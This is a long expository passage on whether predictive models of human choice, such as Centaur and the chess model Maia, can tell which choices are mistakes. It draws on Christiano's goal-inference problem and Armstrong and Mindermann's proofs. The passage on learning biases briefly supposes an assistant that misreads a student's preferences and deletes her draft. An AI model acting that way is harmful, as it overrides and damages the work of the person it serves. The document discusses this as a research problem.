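| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

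The figures are negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), so lower is better within each row. Scores can't be compared across rows, because some tasks are harder to predict. Centaur's score of 0.44 is what a forecaster would get by giving a 64% probability to every choice people went on to make. Llama's 0.58 corresponds to 56%, and the specialised models' 0.56 to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

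The specialised models were tested at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values for everybody. For the new tasks, they took the values from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. With three options, the specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 for random guessing, which mainly shows that values fitted to a task with two options predict poorly when there are three. A model fitted to the new task could have done much better.

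Centaur's size matters little for predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Oh and Gobet suspect that the models are near the limit of possible accuracy, because people's choices are partly random.

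The 14 models did far less well on 18 experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. All of them had beaten the best model not trained on behaviour on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on these. That model was as large as any of the 14, which put the smaller ones at a disadvantage. Even so, the results suggest that training on behaviour helps most with the kinds of experiment in the training data, and that Centaur's good results on new tasks may not extend to every new task.

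In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. This improved its predictions, even for studies that were not in its training data.

### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

When Centaur predicts a participant's tenth choice, it is given that person's first nine. A researcher testing an experiment before recruiting anyone has no such record, so the model must generate every choice itself, and each choice becomes part of the history for the next.

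*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that predicts people's next choices well may not behave like them when it makes the choices itself. For example, people might play a game with two buttons, where the first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice after several rounds and switch buttons. A crude model that predicts everyone will repeat their last choice will be right in almost every round, since it misses only the switch. But if the model plays the game alone, it will keep pressing the first button long after the odds have swapped.

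Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed buttons. Llama's play looked more natural. Namazova and colleagues compared both with a simple learning model rather than with people, so the test gives clearer evidence of a gap between predicting and playing than of how far Centaur is from human behaviour.

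Their second test did use human data. In the horizon task, participants choose between two options with uncertain rewards and know whether they have one free choice left or six. People with six choices explore more at first, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur, playing alone, did not reproduce this difference.

Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and they estimated that it explored about as much as people do. But a model can earn a human-like total while exploring at the wrong times, so the similar totals don't show that Centaur explores as people do. The two teams also measured exploration differently. Binz and colleagues estimated a single number for how strongly each player favoured the less familiar option, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players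 picked the better option over the rounds.

The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which isn't in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and must notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. A researcher who used Centaur to design a new card-sorting study would have expected participants to make many more errors than they do.

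### Whether Centaur uses the task

Centaur might also predict well without using information about the task. People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, so a model can often predict the next choice from the previous ones alone. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without any description of the task (*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, 2025).

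Liu and Ding also took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (News reports, including Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, gave the wording as "Please choose option A".) A model that followed this order would have scored very badly. Centaur kept predicting people's actual choices and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the letters that participants had pressed, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four.

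Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. But the rest of the document still showed the participant pressing other keys as well as J. A sensible forecaster who saw that would also expect this person to keep ignoring the order to always press J. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They removed parts of the text and measured how much of the models' advantage over random guessing was left:

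R = (NLL of guessing − NLL with the changed text) / (NLL of guessing − NLL with the full text).

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.40 with the full text and 0.45 without the instructions, it improves on guessing by 0.29 and 0.24, so R is 0.24/0.29, or about 83%.

| Text given to the model | Advantage left |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Details of what participants saw and learned replaced with phrases such as "a shape" | −12% |
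| Only the choices, with a minimal list of options | −26% |

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. Vague phrases such as "a shape" may have hurt the predictions because they were new to the models, as well as because they left out information. But the test is evidence against the idea that the models only continue a pattern of key presses. The models rely heavily on what participants saw and what they were told after each choice, and much less on the instructions. Their predictions could therefore still mislead a researcher who wants to know how people would do the same task if told to work quickly instead of carefully.

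Centaur's developers did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study. When Centaur came out, Binz said in Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community". Two groups that have since evaluated it, Namazova and colleagues and Oh and Gobet, thank him for advice on how to do so.

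### Prediction and explanation

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, has called Centaur "absurd" as a model of the mind. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 Science news article, reports two of his team's tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Peters (2025), summarising the team's paper in the lecture notes *Large-scale models*, gives a lower figure of 64 items, which is still far beyond human memory. Centaur recalled nothing from longer lists, whereas people tend to remember part of a list that is too long to recall in full.

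Centaur had predicted people's answers well on memory tests of ordinary length, so its failure on long lists matters little for forecasting another such test, but much more for judging whether it has learned why people forget. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a Centaur with human-like memory would explain nothing, because predicting behavior successfully doesn't amount to explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as a clock with hands but works quite differently.

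Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested a similar point using the two-step search for rewards. They gave other language models a description of the task but didn't train them on people's choices. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If different systems can predict equally well, good predictions can't show that any one of them works as the mind does.

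Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory of the mind. They also showed how an unexplained prediction can help find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the original researchers' theories but worse than Centaur.

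Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In these choices, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new model that gave some weight to both the majority's view and the experts' reliability predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and it is easy to understand how it works.

The new model still doesn't show whether people were right to side with the reliable expert, which depends on how much more reliable she was and what the buyer wanted from the product. Centaur would have the same limitation even if Binz's team fixed every fault that critics have found. Suppose a future version plays the two-button game exactly as people do, for the same reasons, and changes buttons six rounds after the odds swap. That is too slow for a player who knew when the swap was coming, but it may be sensible caution for one who didn't,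 because even a good button sometimes fails to pay several times in a row. Errors can be counted in the card-sorting test only because its designers chose a rule in advance and scored every card against it.

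## Why a perfect predictor can leave mistakes undetermined

Even a perfect forecast of someone's choices might not show which of them are mistakes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed this problem in 2015 as the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to work out, at least approximately, what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of experiences. He called it easy because in real life we see only a small part of the table, but he thought even this version was wide open.

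The usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, but Christiano argued that this leads only to better mimicry. An assistant that relied on a perfect model of the woman who took the sure 3,000 pounds would repeat any mistakes she makes, and a lower NLL doesn't show which of her choices to correct.

Christiano accepted that simple assumptions about error work in narrow tasks. A driver wants to reach her destination, so we can treat an occasional wrong turn as noise. He doubted that such assumptions would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that describing how people fall short of their goals would probably be no easier than describing all their behaviour.

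The argument has five steps:

1. A perfect predictor of a person's choices has her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation.
2. More than one combination of planner and reward function produces that policy.
3. Some of these combinations disagree about which of her choices are mistakes.
4. Her policy therefore doesn't determine which of her choices are mistakes.
5. To decide, we need something besides her policy.

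Armstrong and Mindermann think that identifying a person's mistakes requires a normative assumption about what she wants or how rational she is, which we can't infer from her behaviour. Their argument concerns choices that are mistakes by the person's own aims. We can mark answers to the Linda problem without knowing what the respondent wants, but we do so using probability theory, not a record of how people answer.

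### Three accounts that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. So if we can assume any planner, a woman who takes the sure 3,000 pounds might love money, hate it or not care about it.

They also describe three combinations, which they call degenerate, that fit every possible policy. A woman might choose the sure 3,000 in the first 1979 problem and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

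| Planner | Her reward | How she chooses | Her mistakes | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for each option she chose, 0 for the others | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | None | Repeat her choices |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each option she chose, 0 for the others | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | Every choice | Do the opposite each time |
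| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these choices whatever the rewards are | None, since nothing matters to her | Anything |

In the first problem, the greedy planner assigns 1 to the sure sum and 0 to the gamble, and takes the option with the larger number. The anti-greedy planner assigns −1 to the sure sum and 0 to the gamble, and takes the option with the smaller number. The indifferent planner ignores the numbers and takes the sure sum by reflex. Let R(s, a) be 1 if she takes action a in situation s, and 0 otherwise. Then the greedy planner applied to R, the anti-greedy planner applied to −R, and the indifferent planner applied to 0 all yield the policy π.

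These three accounts predict her choices exactly as well as the two advisers' accounts, in which she either misjudges an 80% chance or likes a guarantee, though nobody would describe a real person in these ways. The five accounts lead to four different recommendations. If she misjudges the chance, the assistant should take the gamble in the first problem and keep the 20% chance in the second. If she likes guarantees, or if the greedy account is right, the assistant should repeat both choices. If the anti-greedy account is right, it should reverse both, and if the indifferent account is right, it can choose either option in each problem.

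In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host asked the AI researcher Rohin Shah about a person who pursues one goal perfectly and another who has exactly the opposite goal but always does the worst thing for it. Shah agreed that we can't tell the two apart by their behaviour without further assumptions.

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can't rule out a bad result by being careful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between the best result available and the result the person gets. Whatever the assistant does, some possible reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, the regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, the regret is 1 on average, and no other strategy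 guarantees a lower average.

### Why the simplest account may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not exclude the anti-greedy account, even though that account seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and they prove that degenerate accounts like this one are among the simplest that fit.

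The proof converts any account that fits the woman's behaviour into a degenerate one. The original account contains a planner and a reward function, and one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns them into her policy. A few more instructions turn her policy into a degenerate account. For example, "give 1 to whatever she chooses and 0 to everything else" creates the greedy planner's reward function. If the simplest account takes 1,000,000 characters and each of the two conversions adds 50, every degenerate account takes at most 1,000,100.

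They also prove that reversing an account adds little to its complexity. If a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. So for an account in which she wants money and usually gets it, there is another of about the same complexity in which she hates money and usually fails to avoid it.

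Both results assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character, and researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such a language. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. If we also count a program's running time, the indifferent account still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. If we require the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex, we exclude the three accounts in the table, but not one that explains half of her choices with an indifferent planner and the other half with a reward function fitted to them.

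The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the account people would accept as a fair description of her wants and biases is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They point to the detail it needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. It would also depend on who is judging, since cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Many people have also looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

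These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If the brain combines wants with an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may do the same. The degenerate accounts would then have to contain the sensible account and add to it, so Occam's razor would narrowly favour the sensible one.

Even so, the margin would be small enough to depend on the choice of programming language, and the reversed account might not be longer at all. A program that picks the lowest number from a list of costs is as short as one that picks the highest number from a list of rewards. So even if we doubt the conjecture, simplicity alone won't reliably distinguish a woman who wants money from one who hates it. Occam's razor is still useful for forecasting her behaviour, but it is harder to divide a good forecast into what she wants and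 how she pursues it, because every division gives the same forecasts.

### One choice rate, two strengths of preference

In practice, researchers avoid the strangest accounts by assuming a particular planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For a choice between A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

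where the gap is the reward from A minus the reward from B, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she nearly always takes the better option.

Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, and we measure his rewards in pounds. If β is 1, tea must be worth £1 more to him than coffee, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. If β is 0.1, tea must be worth £10 more, because the probability depends only on β times the gap. Either way, choosing coffee is a mistake, but it costs him £1 if β is 1 and £10 if β is 0.1. An assistant that could get him tea instead of coffee for a £3 delivery fee should do so if the gap is £10 but not if it is £1.

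When β is 1, taking the natural logarithm of each choice's probability turns a perfect forecast into a reward function that fits it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this also works for long sequences of choices. In the first 1979 problem, where 80% of people took the sure sum, the sure sum gets a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the gamble gets ln 0.2 = −1.61. With these rewards, the Boltzmann model returns the original 80% and 20%. The rewards are the earlier NLL scores with the signs reversed, so they are just the forecast in another form.

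The Boltzmann model can also give bad answers when people err in the same direction every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she underestimated the work. A model that allows only random error can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A model that assumes she cares too much about the short term may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

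More recent methods allow for several kinds of error at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied language models playing three games about shared resources. They assumed that a player may care about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and that it may look only one step ahead, undervalue the future, repeat its last move or choose imprecisely. Estimating these preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The method can attribute a selfish move to short-sightedness, but only because the researchers included short-sightedness among the possible errors. It may record an error they left out as a preference.

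### The same choices in two different worlds

A person can also make a mistake because she misperceives the results of her choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person with distorted perception can act exactly like someone who perceives accurately but lives in a different world.

Consider a student who can revise by testing herself or by rereading her notes. Testing works 80% of the time and rereading works 40% of the time. But she judges each session by how easy it felt. She counts a session that worked as a success only 20% of the time, and a session that didn't work as a success 70% of the time. If μ is a method's true success rate, u = 0.2 and v = 0.7, then the rate she perceives is

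ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For testing, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.30. For rereading, it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.50. Rereading is the worse method but looks better to her, so she gradually comes to prefer it.

A second student judges her sessions accurately, but she takes a course in which testing actually works 30% of the time and rereading 50%. Both students start with the same expectations. Before each session, each student randomly draws a success rate for each method from her current beliefs and uses the method with the higher draw. This strategy is called Thompson sampling. If both have chosen the same methods and perceived the same results so far, they have the same beliefs, so they choose each method with the same probability. Each method is also as likely to seem successful to one student as to the other. This holds at every session, so any sequence of choices is as likely for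 one student as for the other.

Someone who sees only the choices can predict both students perfectly without knowing which one needs help. The first should switch to testing, and the second should carry on as she is. Biechy and colleagues simulated a similar reversal with three options and trained a program to use 500 choices per user to identify which users had distorted perception. It was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

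The result depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. In another simulation, an observer that saw how often each option really succeeded learned to distinguish the two kinds of user. A teacher could therefore distinguish the two kinds of student by marking their practice tests, but not from a list of their study sessions alone.

### What more data can settle

Even if we already know how a person plans, more data can't always tell us what she values, though it often helps. Suppose a woman takes the bus home instead of the tram. In one account, the bus journey is worth 2 to her and the tram journey is worth 1. In another, the bus journey is still worth 2, but she loves the tram ride, worth 6, and hates the walk from the tram stop, worth −5. The tram journey still totals 1, so both accounts predict that she will take the bus, however many days we watch her.

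A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers such cases. We can add a bonus for reaching a state, such as sitting on the tram, as long as we take it away when the woman leaves that state. Her behaviour can't rule out such changes to her rewards, even if we know her planner and have unlimited data. But as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can make different predictions in another. If the city moves the tram stop to her door, the first account predicts that she will keep taking the bus, and the second predicts that she will switch to the tram.

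The tea drinker's choices can't settle what he wants if his planner is also in doubt. If tea costs £1 more than coffee, the account with β = 1 predicts that he chooses it 50% of the time, and the account with β = 0.1 predicts 71%. Suppose we charge £1 more and he chooses tea half the time. Tea may be worth only £1 more to him, or it may be worth £10 more and he overreacts to prices, so that an extra £1 feels like £10. Both explanations make the same predictions at every price, so to choose between them we have to decide whether his dislike of paying more is a want or a bias.

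Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer a person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. So the observer already knows how the man would respond to every price and how the woman would respond to every new tram stop, and more behavioural data would add nothing. The policy even includes what each would say if we asked about regrets. Those answers could be very useful, but to identify mistakes from them we would have to assume that people understand what they want and report it honestly, or adopt reflective choice as our standard.

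### Looking inside the person

Information about how someone reaches a choice goes beyond her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and has to call or fold. Bob has been betting confidently, as if his hand were even stronger. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he is ahead because of his confidence. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this situation.

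If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which of two procedures she follows. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Reading the code would settle this, but only because we can trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" means what its label suggests. Signals in a brain have no labels, so we would have to work out what each one represents.

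We could still learn a lot from brain data about the woman who took the sure 3,000 pounds. If the data showed that she treats an 80% chance as 70%, this would support the adviser who thinks she misjudged the gamble. If they showed that the gamble made her anxious, we would have to decide whether avoiding anxiety is part of what she wants or whether anxiety stopped her from getting what she wants. Asking what the brain optimises doesn't settle this. Christiano thought the most likely principled answer to that question was something like reproductive success, which is not what we mean by what a person wants.

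Looking inside a predictor gives weaker evidence. The comparisons with Centaur showed that different systems can predict people equally well, so a perfect predictor may forecast the woman's choices through a different process from the one she uses to make them.

### Deliberate interventions

An observer who can't see outcomes can sometimes learn more by changing them. Biechy and colleagues study this for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes, so she may stay with a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 rounds.

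The test is to make the user's preferred option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user notices the failures and gives the option up, while a biased user sees them as successes and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can distinguish the two with any chosen error rate, provided that the user is confident enough and the bias strong enough for that error rate. For one set of values, by their formula, 260 failures were guaranteed to be enough. In simulations, the test reached 95% accuracy in 16 rounds when the observer could also force the user to keep choosing the option, and in 27 rounds when the observer had to wait for the user to choose it.

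The same test can fail for the student's kind of distortion, which doesn't depend on her beliefs. If v were 0, she would see every failure as a failure, as a student with accurate perception does, so forced failures would reveal nothing. With v = 0.7, she would still perceive 70% of the forced failures as successes, and her choices would start to differ from the other student's. Biechy and colleagues don't prove how well an observer could then distinguish the students, and they leave open whether passive observation could ever identify confirmation bias.

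They don't recommend the test for real products because 16 failures in a row would drive most users away and because they think systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test also assumes the user wants successes. Someone who returns to a café after 16 bad meals may have confirmation bias, or she may like the owner. Christiano's complete table covers what she does after any sequence of meals, so a perfect predictor with that table would already predict her return. Interventions help an observer whose record is incomplete, but the observer still has to assume something about what she wants.

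### Learning from tasks with known goals

If we know what someone wants in some tasks, we can study her mistakes there and use them to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. Games are a natural place to start because we can assume that players want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an analysis in which a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With this goal fixed and some restrictions on what the player may believe, researchers can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices.

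Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to model how the agent planned, then used that model to infer the rewards in 1,000 new examples. They calculated what percentage of the maximum available reward someone would collect by acting perfectly on the inferred rewards.

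The researchers compared this method with networks that assumed a particular planner, and with networks that learned the planner and rewards together without being told any rewards. The results below are for an agent that gives in to nearby rewards without expecting to. The researchers also rearranged the walls and measured how well each method then predicted the agent's moves.

| How the network modelled the agent's planning | Moves predicted correctly | Possible reward obtained |
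|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 60.1% | 86.4% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 59.4% | 74.4% |
| Learned planning from tasks with known rewards | 58.6% | 91.1% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, with no such start | 71.1% | 2.6% |

The network that best predicted the agent's moves learned almost nothing about the agent's goals, while the worst predictor learned the most. The best predictor had no starting assumption, so it could settle on any combination of planner and rewards that fitted the agent's moves, and the rewards it found were almost useless. Its predictions weren't perfect, partly because an agent often has several equally good moves, but they held up in new layouts. Good predictions in a changed environment therefore don't guarantee that a model has found the right goals.

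Across all 12 kinds of agent, learning from known rewards obtained 89.5% of the possible reward, compared with 79.7% for assuming the Boltzmann model and 67.0% for assuming perfect planning. But the neural network planned only approximately, which removed much of its advantage. When the agent did plan perfectly, an exact planning formula obtained 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards obtained 86.9%. The same formula obtained only 8.7% when the agent followed the Boltzmann model, so an exact method can fail badly if its assumption about the agent is wrong.

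A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which side has the larger reward, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns more from her move than from the rational person's.

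The method requires knowing the goals in the first set of tasks. Shah and colleagues wrote the rewards for their simulated agents, but with real people, somebody has to say what they wanted. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. The researchers call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different areas of life. For example, a woman who is too cautious with gambles may be reckless in traffic.

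### Where normative assumptions come from

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Language models might acquire similar assumptions from the many judgments about wants and mistakes in their training text.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. We might assume that the woman in the 1979 problems prefers more money to less, and that she tries to get what she wants but sometimes fails. These assumptions rule out all three degenerate accounts. In the anti-greedy account she tries to fail, in the indifferent account she wants nothing, and in the greedy account she wants only to make the choices she makes, however much money they bring her.

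Both advisers' accounts remain possible, however. In both, she likes money and usually acts sensibly. The advisers disagree only about whether a guarantee is worth 300 pounds to her or she misjudged an 80% chance. An assistant could settle this by assuming that a guarantee has no value of its own, but the second adviser denies this.

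## Whether predicting an error requires knowing that it is one

A defender of prediction could reply that a model that predicts choices well enough must already contain the normative assumption the advisers need. In the 1979 problems, most people chose the sure 3,000 in one problem and the 20% chance of 4,000 in another, a pattern psychologists call a bias. A model that predicts both majority choices must have learned this pattern, and it seems odd to say that it has learned a bias without learning what an unbiased person would choose.

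This argument from representation has three steps:

1. A model that forecasts biased choices accurately must represent the bias.
2. A bias is a departure from a standard.
3. The model must therefore represent the standard, so it can tell which choices are mistakes.

A person can predict an error without knowing that it is one. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so he gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. A stranger who saw only a pile of his unmarked homework could learn to predict that answer as well as his teacher could, without ever finding out that it is wrong. The teacher also knows that the correct answer is 5/6, but she knew how to add fractions before she met him. The human experts we know can both predict errors and recognize them, which makes it tempting to think that prediction requires recognition.

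The stranger represents the bias in the sense that she has captured the pattern in the pupil's answers. To reach the conclusion, she would also have to recognise that the pattern departs from correct addition, and accurate forecasts don't require that.

### Forecasts from a fitted curve

Prospect theory can forecast the 1979 choices in the same way as the stranger. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the value of a prize is its amount, and the decision weights are 1 for a certainty, 0.70 for an 80% chance, 0.28 for a 25% chance and 0.24 for a 20% chance. The first gamble is worth 0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800, less than the sure 3,000. In the second problem, the larger prize is worth 0.24 × 4,000 = 960 and the smaller one 0.28 × 3,000 = 840. The theory predicts the majority's choice both times.

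To get percentages, we can put the differences of 200 and 120 into the Boltzmann formula. If β is 0.0069, the forecast is 80% for the sure sum and 70% for the larger prize. Kahneman and Tversky observed 80% and 65%.

A researcher can find such weights by adjusting them until the forecasts match what people chose, without calculating an expected value or marking any answer as wrong. The curve fits equally well whether the gap between 0.70 and 0.80 is an error or a preference for guarantees, so the two advisers could still disagree about which it is.

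People tend to prefer options with a higher expected value, so an accurate forecaster may well calculate something close to it. Knowing which option is guaranteed or which comes first on the page can also improve a forecast, though nobody would judge a choice by its position on the page. A feature can therefore help predict choices without being a standard for judging them, and expected value becomes a standard only when somebody decides to judge choices by it.

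### Predicting blunders in chess

In chess, one program can predict a player's moves while another judges them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one narrow range of ratings. The ranges run from about 1100 to about 1900, and the site's average is 1525. Training rewarded a network for giving a high probability to the move the player made, even if that move lost the game.

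Chess engines, which look for the best move, predict human moves much less accurately than Maia. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, depending on the version and the players' ratings. Leela, a neural-network engine, reached 46% at most, while the best Maia network reached 52.9%. Letting Maia look ahead at possible continuations, which helps an engine play better, lowered its accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

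*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also uses the previous seven positions. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

| System | What it aims for | Tang and colleagues' test | Monroe and colleagues' test |
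|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Best move | 40.4% | Not tested |
| Leela | Best move | 44.5% | Not tested |
| Maia | Human move | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human move | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | Human move | Not tested | 57.1% |

*Otter* (2026) reports that a rival model that also uses the course of the game reached 55.2% on a separate test. No model can get close to 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

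McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to label blunders. They converted its evaluation of each position into a chance of winning, and called a move a blunder if it cut that chance by at least 10 percentage points, such as from 60% to 45%. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, although all the models tended to predict good moves more accurately. Maia's training never used the label, so raising the threshold to 20 points would turn many blunders into ordinary moves without changing Maia's predictions.

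McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves labelled with Stockfish's help. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Its inputs included the players' ratings, the time they had left and the engine's score for the position. They also tried their move predictors on this task, but the specialised network did far better. They don't explain how they adapted the move predictors, so this is only weak evidence that Maia lacks the information.

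### Looking for blunders in Maia's internal activity

Maia could also contain the information without showing it in its predictions. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a simple formula for detecting a fact from a network's internal activity. Maia-2 summarises each position in 1,024 numbers before it predicts a move. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and a high total means "yes". To find the weights, researchers need thousands of positions whose answers they already know.

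Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained probes to read 172 facts about the board from Maia-2's internal activity, such as whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. They kept the positions fixed and varied only the rating that Maia-2 was set to imitate, from below 1100 to at least 2000. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating. So when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat to her knight, its internal activity usually still contains information about the threat.

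They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a move. They used positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and Stockfish's best move at the highest. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating.

This is the best evidence for the argument from representation. A network can predict a weak move while holding most of the information it would need to find a strong one. But the judgments of the moves in this experiment came from outside the network. Jiao and colleagues used the rules of chess to label the 172 facts, none of which was "this move is a blunder". They used Stockfish to select the positions and identify the best moves. They also trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, such as a threat to a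 particular square. Except at the lowest ratings, a layer trained for one concept did worse on the others than the original layer did, so anyone using these layers would first have to know which one suited the position.

A probe for blunders would need labels too. Jiao and colleagues used up to 10,000 labelled positions for each fact. A program can count attackers and defenders from the board alone, but whether a move is a blunder depends on what could happen next. To label blunders, somebody would have to run an engine or ask a strong player.

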